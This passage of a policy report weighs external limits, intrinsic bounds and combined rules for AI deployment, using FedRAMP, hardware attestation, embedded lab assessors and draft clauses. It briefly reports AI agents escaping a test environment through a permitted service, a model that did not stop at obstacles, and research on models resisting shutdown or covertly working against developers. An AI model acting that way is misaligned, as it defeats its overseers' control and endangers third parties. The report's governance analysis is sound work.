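In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which often detects or repairs one. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control. In the firm's case, the payment credential could expire every hour, and the gateway could renew it only after the tests had passed. The agent would then stop if a test failed or if somebody had switched the tests off. It could still do harm before the credential expired, so the firm would still need the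 payment limits as well.

If a failed test stops the agent automatically, every false alarm interrupts its work. An hourly test runs 2,160 times in 90 days. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would stop the agent needlessly about twice in that period, which the firm could probably tolerate. At 1%, it would do so about 22 times, and someone would be tempted to disable the test.

### Continuous monitoring in FedRAMP

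US federal agencies face the examiner's problem on a large scale because they keep data on private companies' cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies rely on one shared assessment of each service. According to Knox Systems' *Continuous Monitoring in FedRAMP*, agencies may presume that an authorised service is adequate only while its provider keeps monitoring it. If the provider stops, each agency has to reconsider whether to use the service.

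FedRAMP has two routes. The older, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls. Providers on this route submit a package every month. According to AuditXYZ's *FedRAMP Continuous Monitoring*, an unsigned online lesson, the package contains the results of scans for software flaws, the status of all open findings, and an inventory of system components with any changes. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* also provides for monthly meetings between a provider and the agencies that use its service.

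The newer route, 20x, moved from a pilot to formal rules in June 2026. It replaces much of the control-by-control paperwork with Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes a provider must demonstrate. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that providers, where reasonable, change their systems by redeploying version-controlled files instead of editing the live system. If the invoice firm worked this way, its firewall rules would be in a file with a complete history, and an examiner could see who had added a fourth host and when.

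The pilot edition of *Key Security Indicators* required a provider to state which automated and manual checks it used for each indicator and how often each ran. AWS reports that automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators. This figure can't serve as *c* in the formula above because it is a share of indicators, not of faults. One automated check might detect every way an outcome could fail, or only the most obvious ones.

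Providers on the 20x route send their government customers an Ongoing Certification Report every three months. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) also requires them to publish up-to-date information about the service both in a form people can read and in JSON, a structured format that software can process. An agency could use the JSON version to automatically compare this quarter's entries with last quarter's. The audit firm Schellman calls machine-readable documentation the biggest bottleneck for most providers that convert from Rev5.

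A provider that reports every three months instead of sending a monthly package can still run its own checks much more often, so it may learn of a fault within the hour. But an agency that relied only on the report would learn of it 45 days later on average. A regulator that adopted this schedule should also require immediate notice of any failed test that affects a declared limit.

Two other FedRAMP rules would suit a bounded-operation requirement. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires independent assessors to examine the provider's validation processes, including whether the automated ones are effective and complete. An assessor of the invoice firm would likewise spend less time reading the firewall's settings and more time trying to make the hourly test give a wrong result. FedRAMP (2026) also holds the provider responsible for the accuracy of its certification package,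 even when an assessor or an outside tool supplied the information, so a firm could not blame its monitoring software for a false entry.

How to handle significant changes is more debatable. FedRAMP is moving from having providers request approval before a change to having them send notifications sorted by category. This avoids giving a regulator of AI deployments more approvals than it could handle. It works less well for changes that could immediately cause a severe loss, such as removing the limit on total daily payments, and the examiner should keep the power to approve those in advance.

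The reform has almost no track record. According to FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring*, the 20x monitoring rules have applied to new certifications since 4 July 2026. Services already certified must comply from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment. FedRAMP certifies only the security of a cloud service, not the behaviour of an AI agent running on it. If an invoice agent paid a fraudster through an approved connection, every indicator could remain unchanged.

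### How hardware attestation works

The reports described so far depend on the honesty and competence of whoever runs the software that produces them. Attestation removes some of that dependence. It is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware of which software it has loaded. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. **Key.** The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures.
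2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it.
3. **Storage.** The hardware combines each hash with the value already in a protected register. Writing *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values, new value = *H*(old value ‖ *H*(software)). Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.
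4. **Challenge.** The verifier, which may be the regulator's computer, sends a random number.
5. **Signature.** The chip signs the register's value together with the random number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
6. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with a value that the examiner has approved.

If everything matches, the verifier can release something the agent needs, such as its hourly payment credential. An altered gateway would have a different measurement and get no credential.

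The approved hash needs as much care as the signature. A hash doesn't show what a program does, so an independent party has to inspect the source code, build the program from it and compute the hash. Every security update changes the hash, so unless the examiner can approve new values quickly, the firm will have to choose between running old software and stopping the agent.

A successful attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded the approved software at startup, but not that the software is free of flaws. An attacker who breaks into a running program may leave the startup measurement unchanged, as OpenAI's agents might have done when they got out through a service they were allowed to use. The measurement also doesn't cover settings that the program reads later unless the designers included them. The firm should therefore put the gateway's limits and its signed tool list in the measured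 files.

The designers can also include the model's weights. The verifier then knows that the agent runs the same file that the examiner's testers used, which is useful when a host might substitute a cheaper or retrained model. This doesn't establish how the model will behave, since a model that falls for a false invoice has the same hash before and after.

Attestation is also limited to the machine it measures. Of the five places that hold the invoice firm's settings, the firm could attest only the gateway, and the firewall if it ran on the same machine. The other three belong to other companies, and a signed measurement of the gateway does not show whether the payment service still enforces the $60,000 total. It also does not rule out a second, unattested copy of the agent elsewhere in the firm. To guard against such a copy, the payment service would have to refuse any request that did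 not come through the attested gateway.

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, applies attestation to AI evaluations. Its prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 model inside protected hardware. The design lets an auditor keep the test questions secret and a developer keep the weights secret, while others can verify which model produced the score. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute brought attestation to consumer products that year, using it to protect personal data that an AI model processes on a server. These uses show that attestation can work with AI models, but they were meant to protect data or authenticate a test score, so they don't show that it can keep an agent within a spending cap.

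Physical attacks have weakened some of the hardware that attestation relies on, so an examiner should ask which chips the firm uses and who has physical access to them.

### Choosing a verifier

The invoice firm can verify its own environment more cheaply and in more detail than anyone else can. It knows about the old connection that nobody documented, and it can run tests every hour. But it wants the agent to keep working, and it may hold the same mistaken belief about its settings as the person who chose them. Its tests are good evidence only if someone outside the firm has checked how they work and the results go somewhere the firm cannot edit them.

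A cloud provider is better placed to report on the machines it runs. It can read the network rules in force and keep logs that neither the firm nor the agent can alter, and it could do this in the same format for thousands of customers. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would require providers to verify those customers' identities. But a provider can't vouch for a payment service on another company's systems or know what an allowed host does with the data it receives. It also has a financial interest in the firm's usage and may sell the AI model too. A sensible division would be for the provider to certify settings on its own platform and for the firm to remain responsible for the whole environment.

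An accredited assessor, meaning one whose competence an official body has checked, can look across all five places, but usually visits rarely and is paid by the company it examines. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning assessors itself. Expertise is harder to arrange. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can correct a reviewer's slips but cannot make up for a lack of understanding. They also argue that when an external system controls a model's output, an evaluator should judge the two together. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly said of AI agents that someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An assessor of the invoice agent would need to know both payment systems and language models.

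### Assessors inside AI companies

A regulator could also rely on outside staff who work inside a company. This would be far too expensive for an invoice agent, but it might suit the underlying model's developer, which holds the weights and runs unreleased models internally. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such arrangements in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes, but it can require redactions in set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

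OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments. Apollo looks for signs that models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations and sets out the terms in unusual detail.

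| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Editorial control, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
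| Redactions | Set categories of sensitive information, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain the effect of restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

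The companies have reasons for restricting publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both feared assessors might carry trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information that labs most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk.

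Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redaction was much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated there that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

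A reader of the November assessment has to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. An examiner wouldn't have to if the law gave the regulator the unredacted version in confidence. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, the complete findings already go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a licensing decision, sending them to the regulator too would probably matter more than widening the right to publish. Publication would still matter to everyone else, including anyone who wanted to check on the regulator.

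In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies do not make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is well behaved, but it has less force against certifying an environment, because an assessor can check in a minute whether the payment service refuses a payment of $5,001.

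Embedded assessors at a developer could check facts such as who can copy the weights and whether the test environments are offline. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so an examiner should not assume that they cover either of these facts. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Until standards exist, the examiner should read the terms of each assessment before relying on its conclusions.

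### The minimum evidence file for the invoice agent

The file below assumes that the firm has adopted the change control plan described earlier, with its $60,000 daily total and an employee who releases each payment. The firm keeps the file up to date, and the examiner can open it at any time. The hourly results go to storage that neither the firm nor the agent can alter, and a missing result counts as a failure. Gaps are easy to find because 90 days should produce 2,160 results.

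| Evidence | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the model version, tools, credentials and allowed hosts, and where each allowed host can send data | The firm, with a signature from someone who does not add tools | At approval and after every change |
| Settings in force at all five places, beside the declared values | The firm for its gateway and firewall; the other companies for their own services | At approval and every 90 days |
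| Results of the one-off configuration test | An assessor who did not build the environment | At approval and at each full re-examination |
| Hourly test results, with a list of faults the test cannot detect | The firm's gateway | Every hour |
| Results of planted faults | The assessor | Every 90 days, on dates the firm does not know |
| Attestation of the gateway, including its limits and tool list, with the approved value | The hardware; the assessor computes the approved value | At each start and each hourly renewal of the credential |
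| Record of changes to payment limits and permissions | The payment service and the accounting system, directly to the examiner | Immediately if a change loosens a limit, otherwise every 90 days |
| Tests showing that this model version cannot defeat these limits | The assessor, with the developer's help | At approval and after every model change |
| Evidence about custody of the weights, if the approval depends on it | The developer or its embedded assessors | At approval, and immediately after a breach |
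| Proof that a failed test stops the agent and alerts a named person | The firm, with the assessor watching | Every 90 days |

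## Writing the rule to accept external limits, require intrinsic bounds, or combine them

Nearly everything in the invoice firm's evidence file concerns the agent's environment. The wording of the law determines whether such a file is enough, and ControlAI's wording leaves the question open. A legislator could settle it by accepting external limits as proof that a system is bounded, requiring bounds in the model itself, or requiring a combination of the two.

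### The case for accepting external limits

An examiner can check an external limit without understanding the model. A payment service with a $5,000 limit will refuse a $5,001 payment whichever model prepared it, so the same test still works after a firm switches to another supplier's model. The firm can also tighten the limit within minutes of learning about a new danger, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model to change what it can do.

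Financial law already relies on external limits. The market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to run automatic checks that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The broker must control those checks even if a customer's software generates the orders, but the rule does not require anyone to prove how the trading algorithm will behave.

Financial supervisors have been slower to set rules for AI agents. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), the main American guidance on banks' use of models, revised by three agencies in April 2026, excludes agentic AI and leaves agents to each bank's general risk management. The paper also lists guidance on agents from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, among the sources of firms' obligations.

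Ordinary audits can catch an agent whose access is too broad. Guda and colleagues used agents to check the identities of applicants for consumer credit, and gave them accounts with far more access than any one task needed. Access reviews found permissions that nobody could justify, which counted as a control failure even though no attack had taken place.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants external limits on a much larger scale. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised March 2025) argues against building superintelligence. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation behind any model's output, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Chips could help enforce these caps by connecting only to chips on an approved list and stopping after a set amount of work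 until an outside "governor" let them continue. A thief who stole a model would face the same restrictions if the only chips powerful enough to run it had these controls.

Those caps are far too high to bound an invoice agent. If the agent's model used 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, processing 100,000 tokens a minute would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 1/300,000 of the speed limit. Aguirre designed the caps to prevent superintelligence. He concedes that computation is a crude proxy for capability and that cheaper hardware will make the caps harder to maintain.

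The main weakness of a rule based on external limits is that it protects people only where somebody maintains the limits. A manager can also loosen them as quickly as tighten them.

### Proving that an external limit holds

Mathematical proof could make some external limits much more reliable. Take the invoice firm's daily total. Let *s* be the amount paid so far today, *x* the next payment and *L* the limit of $60,000. The payment service follows one rule:

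- if *s* + *x* ≤ *L*, it makes the payment and replaces *s* with *s* + *x*;
- otherwise, it refuses and leaves *s* unchanged.

At the start of the day *s* is zero, and neither branch can raise it above *L*, so it never exceeds *L*. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it would hold for an agent of any intelligence, provided every payment goes through this program and the computer runs it correctly.

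But the proof covers only the stated conditions. If the service accepted negative payments, an agent could enter −$50,000 to reduce the running total, then pay out another $50,000. The recorded total would stay within the limit while the firm lost more than $60,000. To prevent this, the programmer has to add the condition that *x* is positive. A condition that no payment may go to a fraudster would be much harder to write, because the program has no reliable way to identify fraudsters.

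Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that developers should build powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) cites their work and proposes proving mathematically that the most advanced systems are controllable, including that they will never resist being turned off.

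AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, as the formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Critics of provable safety object that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which may leave out something important about the real system. A proof that OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection would have been correct, but the agents still got out through a flaw in a service they were allowed to use. There is also no agreed mathematical definition of resisting shutdown. An agent that finishes a payment before it stops might be resisting shutdown, or it might just be avoiding leaving the payment incomplete.

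### The case for requiring intrinsic bounds

An intrinsic bound protects people from careless deployers and from those who never apply for approval. Suppose 10,000 firms run the same model, and each has a 2% chance of leaving out an important limit. About 200 would omit it, and a regulator could find them only by inspecting thousands of environments. If the model lacked the dangerous ability, one thorough examination of the model would cover every firm.

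The clearest demand for intrinsic bounds comes from the campaign for international "red lines", or absolute prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views, calls for systems to be "intrinsically constrained by design" so that they never cross a red line, even if a user tells them to. Developers would have to prove this before deployment or redesign their systems.

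The essay admits that developers of large language models probably cannot provide such proof today, because they don't understand well enough how the models work. Even if they did, the analysis would probably show that the models would cross the lines, because the models learn by imitating people, who do not always behave safely. The essay still defends the requirement, arguing that nuclear regulators set a required level of reliability whether or not an applicant knows how to reach it, and that the public should not have to accept a risk of extinction just because developers do not understand their own technology.

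Testing alone is unlikely to meet such a requirement. If a law allowed one violation in a million runs, a developer would need about 3 million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that its model complied. The result would apply only to inputs like those tested. Attackers search for unusual inputs, and one could publish a successful prompt for thousands of others to use. According to the red-lines essay, this makes statistical error bounds insufficient.

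Its examples are less strict than its principle. One red line would make a system unable to carry out public surveillance, but another would make it refuse to help with biological weapons, which is only a disposition, not an inability. That refusal applies to an "unauthorised user", so something outside the model would have to check who the user is.

The prohibited behaviour also needs a precise definition. The essay suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. This should be easier for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for power-seeking. An agent that asks for more computing time might be seeking power or just have a large job to do.

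### The case for combining them

A combined rule would require developers to build safer models and to add protection in case those models fail. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight colleagues recommend this in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They want systems designed not to cross red lines, with built-in safeguards as a backup if the safety case proves wrong, as in aviation and nuclear energy. They also think complying with a red line should take much more than a simple filter on a model's output. However, they stress that they do not necessarily want regulators to adopt the red lines they list, so their article supports the general approach more than any particular law.

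Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models also fits a combined rule. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, had already written in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that it wanted AI "within limits" and not "an unbounded and unlimited entity". *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, September 2026) reports that the code is meant to keep systems firmly under human control. According to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the code takes priority over users' preferences, bans cyberattacks absolutely, and forbids models to use deception or collusion to escape human control.

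Human control requires a person who can stop the model and a model that does not resist being stopped. Microsoft would have to train the model to cooperate, and training can make cooperation a tendency but cannot guarantee it. Microsoft's draft code of conduct covers only the company's own MAI models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

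#### Tiers of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute would make the requirements depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Institute published its version in February 2025, and Aguirre's followed a month later in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. Both versions use the same tiers but require different evidence before deployment.

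| Tier | Systems covered | Future of Life Institute | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Safety audits by national authorities | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | An approved assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level | A safety case to the same effect, with independent audits |
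| 3 | Strong in all three | Formal verification, including of controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus similar requirements and alignment with human values |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same |

The change in tier 3 matters to an applicant who relies on external limits. Few developers could formally verify a general-purpose model, but a safety case can include evidence about the model's environment.

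The definition of autonomy also matters. The Institute counts a system as autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without significant human oversight. Aguirre also includes systems that someone could "easily" make capable of this. Under the Institute's wording, the invoice firm could argue that its agent is not autonomous because an employee releases each payment. Aguirre's wording would probably defeat that argument, since the firm could easily remove that step.

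#### How much a combined rule adds

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of misbehaving when it gets the opportunity, and its external limits have a 1% chance of being down at that moment. If these failures are independent, a rule that requires both protections reduces the chance of harm to 0.01%. A rule that accepts either would leave it at 1%, because an applicant would usually provide only the cheaper one.

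A single mistake can also disable both protections, as it did in Anthropic's tests. If *a* is the chance that the model misbehaves, *b* the chance that the limits are down and *c* the chance of a shared mistake, then:

chance of harm = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*

With *c* at 0.5%, the chance of harm is about 0.51%, or 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Two protections would then provide little more safety than one. Examiners should therefore spend as much effort looking for shared causes of failure as testing each protection.

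Combined rules cost more because the developer and the deployer both have to produce evidence. A busy regulator may also be tempted to accept a superficial test of the model when it comes with a thorough firewall report. A legislator can reduce that risk by setting a minimum standard for each part.

### An objection to fixed limits

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) against basing AI regulation mainly on fixed limits, because AI systems vary so much and change so quickly that a regulator cannot decide in advance where to set those limits. They propose "management-based regulation", which would require firms to oversee their systems continuously but let them decide how. The law would work like a dog's leash, allowing some freedom as long as a person keeps hold of it.

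This approach would suit many faults that no fixed limit would catch. In the credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, the agents relied on an outdated policy document and demanded unnecessary checks from customers. An internal audit found the problem, which a spending cap or firewall would not have detected.

But a leash can fail when the person holding it stops paying attention. Coglianese and Crum themselves describe a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, in which a self-driving car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but failed to identify her as a person. The human driver, who was supposed to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. An invoice agent that can empty an account in 27 minutes needs a fixed limit on payments as well as an attentive manager. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed performance tests for narrow tools, such as AI-assisted braking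 systems, so the disagreement is mainly about general-purpose models.

### How other safety laws choose

#### Machinery and high-risk AI

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers first to remove or reduce hazards through the design of the machine, then to add protective measures against the hazards that remain, and finally to warn users about any that are left. A manufacturer cannot leave an avoidable hazard in place and rely on a guard or a warning label.

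Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems. The provider must reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then use control measures for risks it cannot eliminate, and inform or train deployers where needed.

This supports a combined rule, but "design" in these laws covers more than intrinsic bounds. A manufacturer bolts a guard to a saw and sells the two together, but a firewall stays behind when someone copies a model. Article 9(5) also concerns the whole AI system, so a provider could call a payment limit in its own software part of the design, even though the model has no such limit.

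#### Nuclear reactors

American nuclear law requires protection both in the reactor core and around it. General design criterion 11 requires a core whose own physics tends to counteract a rapid rise in the nuclear reaction. In most reactors, for example, hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the reaction. Criterion 16 requires a containment structure that is essentially leak-tight. A plant must meet both criteria. The Chernobyl reactor was weak on both counts, since boiling coolant could increase its power and it had no full containment building.

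Criterion 11 requires a reactor core to have a stabilising tendency under specified conditions, which engineers can calculate and measure. It is a useful model for an AI law because it does not require proof that an accident is impossible. A legislator could similarly require evidence that an AI model tends to stop when it meets a legitimate obstacle, without claiming that this tendency alone makes the model safe.

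#### Genetically modified organisms

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA let researchers use weakened organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory, which can reduce the physical containment they need. For some experiments with primate DNA, the original 1976 edition let researchers use either the most secure type of laboratory with a weakened bacterium or the next most secure type with one that had passed further tests.

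An AI law could copy this by allowing looser network rules for a model whose developer had filtered dangerous subjects out of its training data. But this trade depends on measuring how well the bound holds. For one class of weakened organisms, the guidelines require that no more than about one in 100 million escape under specified conditions. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a language model, which may regain the filtered knowledge through further training or a web search. Until developers can measure how long a bound lasts, the nuclear approach is safer than the biological one.

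### Three model clauses

The following clauses are drafts. A "listed harm" is one the regulator has defined, and the "authorised level" is the highest probability of that harm the law permits. To "show" something, an applicant would have to meet the standard that Keep the Future Human sets for a guarantee, which is a number for the probability and a reason to believe it.

> **Clause A (external limits).** Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system unless enforced limits on its surroundings keep every listed harm below the authorised level. The applicant must show that the system cannot defeat those limits. Approval lapses while any limit is missing or unverified.

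> **Clause B (intrinsic bounds).** Nobody may supply or deploy a model unless its developer shows that every listed harm would stay below the authorised level wherever someone could realistically run the model. In showing this, the developer may not rely on external limits and must account for further training up to a prescribed amount.

> **Clause C (combined).** (1) The developer must reduce every listed harm in the model as far as technically feasible, and report what remains. (2) The system must also satisfy Clause A. (3) Nobody may release a copy that they cannot recall if it could cause a listed harm without a deployer's own data or credentials. (4) Strong evidence under one paragraph does not excuse missing evidence under another.

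Clause B does not cover development, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. A legislature that chose this clause would still need another rule for laboratories, where the 2026 incidents happened.

### Applying the clauses

Assume that the regulator has listed unauthorised payments above $100,000 and attacks on other people's computers.

#### The invoice agent

The agent could satisfy Clause A if its payments were limited to a total of $60,000 a day, an employee released each payment, and there were good evidence that the agent could not break into the three hosts. The firm could collect most of this evidence itself, with some help from the model's developer.

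Clause B would reject the agent because its general-purpose model can write attack code, even though processing invoices does not require that ability. Replacing that model with the small one that only reads invoices would remove this problem but not the risk of a false payment. The small model might read $4,000 as $400,000, and Clause B does not allow the firm to count the payment limit that would stop the error. Clause B is therefore a poor rule for harms that depend on a deployer's credential.

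Under Clause C, the firm would provide the same evidence as under Clause A, and the developer would report what it had done to reduce dangerous behaviour in the model. The developer could use one report for all its customers. If the report cost $2 million and 10,000 customers split the cost equally, each would pay $200.

#### A model with published weights

Suppose a developer wants to publish a general-purpose model that can write attack code. Clause A would require the developer to contain the model during training and every later deployer to obtain approval. It would not clearly prevent the developer from publishing the model. Criminals would then download it and use it without the approval that responsible companies would apply for.

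Clause B and paragraph 3 of Clause C would both prohibit publication. The clauses differ on a less dangerous model that could make a false payment but could not attack a computer. Clause B would still prohibit publication, but Clause C would allow the developer to publish the model because a false payment requires a deployer's credential. Each deployer would still need payment limits.

This is a major drawback for people who value open models, since any model good enough at programming might be impossible to publish lawfully. They could fairly argue that open models also help defenders. But a regulator cannot reverse publication if the damage turns out to exceed the benefits, so lawmakers have to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

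#### A highly capable cyber model

A model like Claude Mythos can attack computer systems by design, so it fails Clause B. The law would then deny it to defenders too.

Clause A would allow restricted access if the developer could secure the weights, isolate its tests and keep out intruders. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have struggled to show that it met these conditions, because intruders reached Mythos Preview and some tests had no network block.

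Clause C would also require the developer to reduce the model's tendency to attack systems outside its assigned target. Under paragraph 1, usability alone would not have justified releasing the version of Mythos 5 that lacked the training to stop at obstacles. Anthropic could still have cited its alignment tests, which showed little benefit from that training, so the effectiveness of paragraph 1 depends on the quality of the developer's tests.

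| System | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent with the added limits | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed, with a report from the developer |
| General-purpose model with published weights that can write attack code | Publication probably allowed; each deployment needs approval | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Highly capable cyber model with restricted access | Allowed if the limits and custody of the weights hold | Prohibited | Allowed on the same conditions, after feasible reductions in the model |

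Clause C gives the most sensible results in these cases, though it is the most expensive to administer. A legislature could reduce the cost by applying only Clause A to harms that no copy could cause without the deployer's own data or credentials.

### Liability when a limit lapses

Suppose the invoice firm's firewall fails, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer, causing $3 million of damage. The firm has $1 million in assets and insurance. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the supplier would have to prove that somebody was careless, and might recover nothing if the firm had followed reasonable procedures.

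Aguirre proposes strict, joint and several liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Strict" means the victim does not have to prove fault, and "joint and several" means the victim can claim the whole loss from any responsible party. If the law held the developer responsible too, the supplier could collect $1 million from the firm and $2 million from the developer. The developer would then have good reason to check its customers' limits, but also to refuse small customers who could not share the cost of an accident.

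Keep the Future Human would return some systems to ordinary liability through "safe harbors". One covers narrow systems designed and trained specifically for a limited set of tasks. Another covers passive systems that could take very little action even after modest modification. The invoice agent would qualify for neither, because it runs on a general-purpose model and its restrictions are outside that model. Its best chance would be the safe harbor for systems whose risk analysis shows negligible expected harm, because that analysis could take external limits into account.

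The three clauses would lead to different defaults:

- **Clause A:** The deployer would be liable, because it promised to maintain the limits. The developer would share liability if it had caused the lapse or given false evidence about the model.
- **Clause B:** The developer would be liable if the model caused a harm that it had supposedly ruled out. A failed firewall would not excuse it, because it could not rely on one.
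- **Clause C:** Both would be liable to the victim, and could then divide the cost according to who caused the lapse and whether the developer had made the reductions it reported.

If a payment service or security contractor removed the limit by mistake, the victim should still be able to claim from the deployer, because the victim might never find out whose setting was wrong. The deployer could then recover the money from its supplier.

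Any safe harbor that depends on an external limit should end when the limit lapses, even if nobody has noticed. A firm relying on the limit would then have a financial reason to test it every hour instead of every quarter. But a developer should keep its protection if it could not have known about the lapse and did not encourage it.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms. A firm with $2 million could pay only 0.2% of a $1 billion loss, so liability would give it little reason to prevent the other 99.8%. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks to the public and wants licensing as well. The red-lines essay also points out that penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. For such harms, the law should require the system to stop automatically when a limit lapses, and the examiner should test this before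 granting approval.
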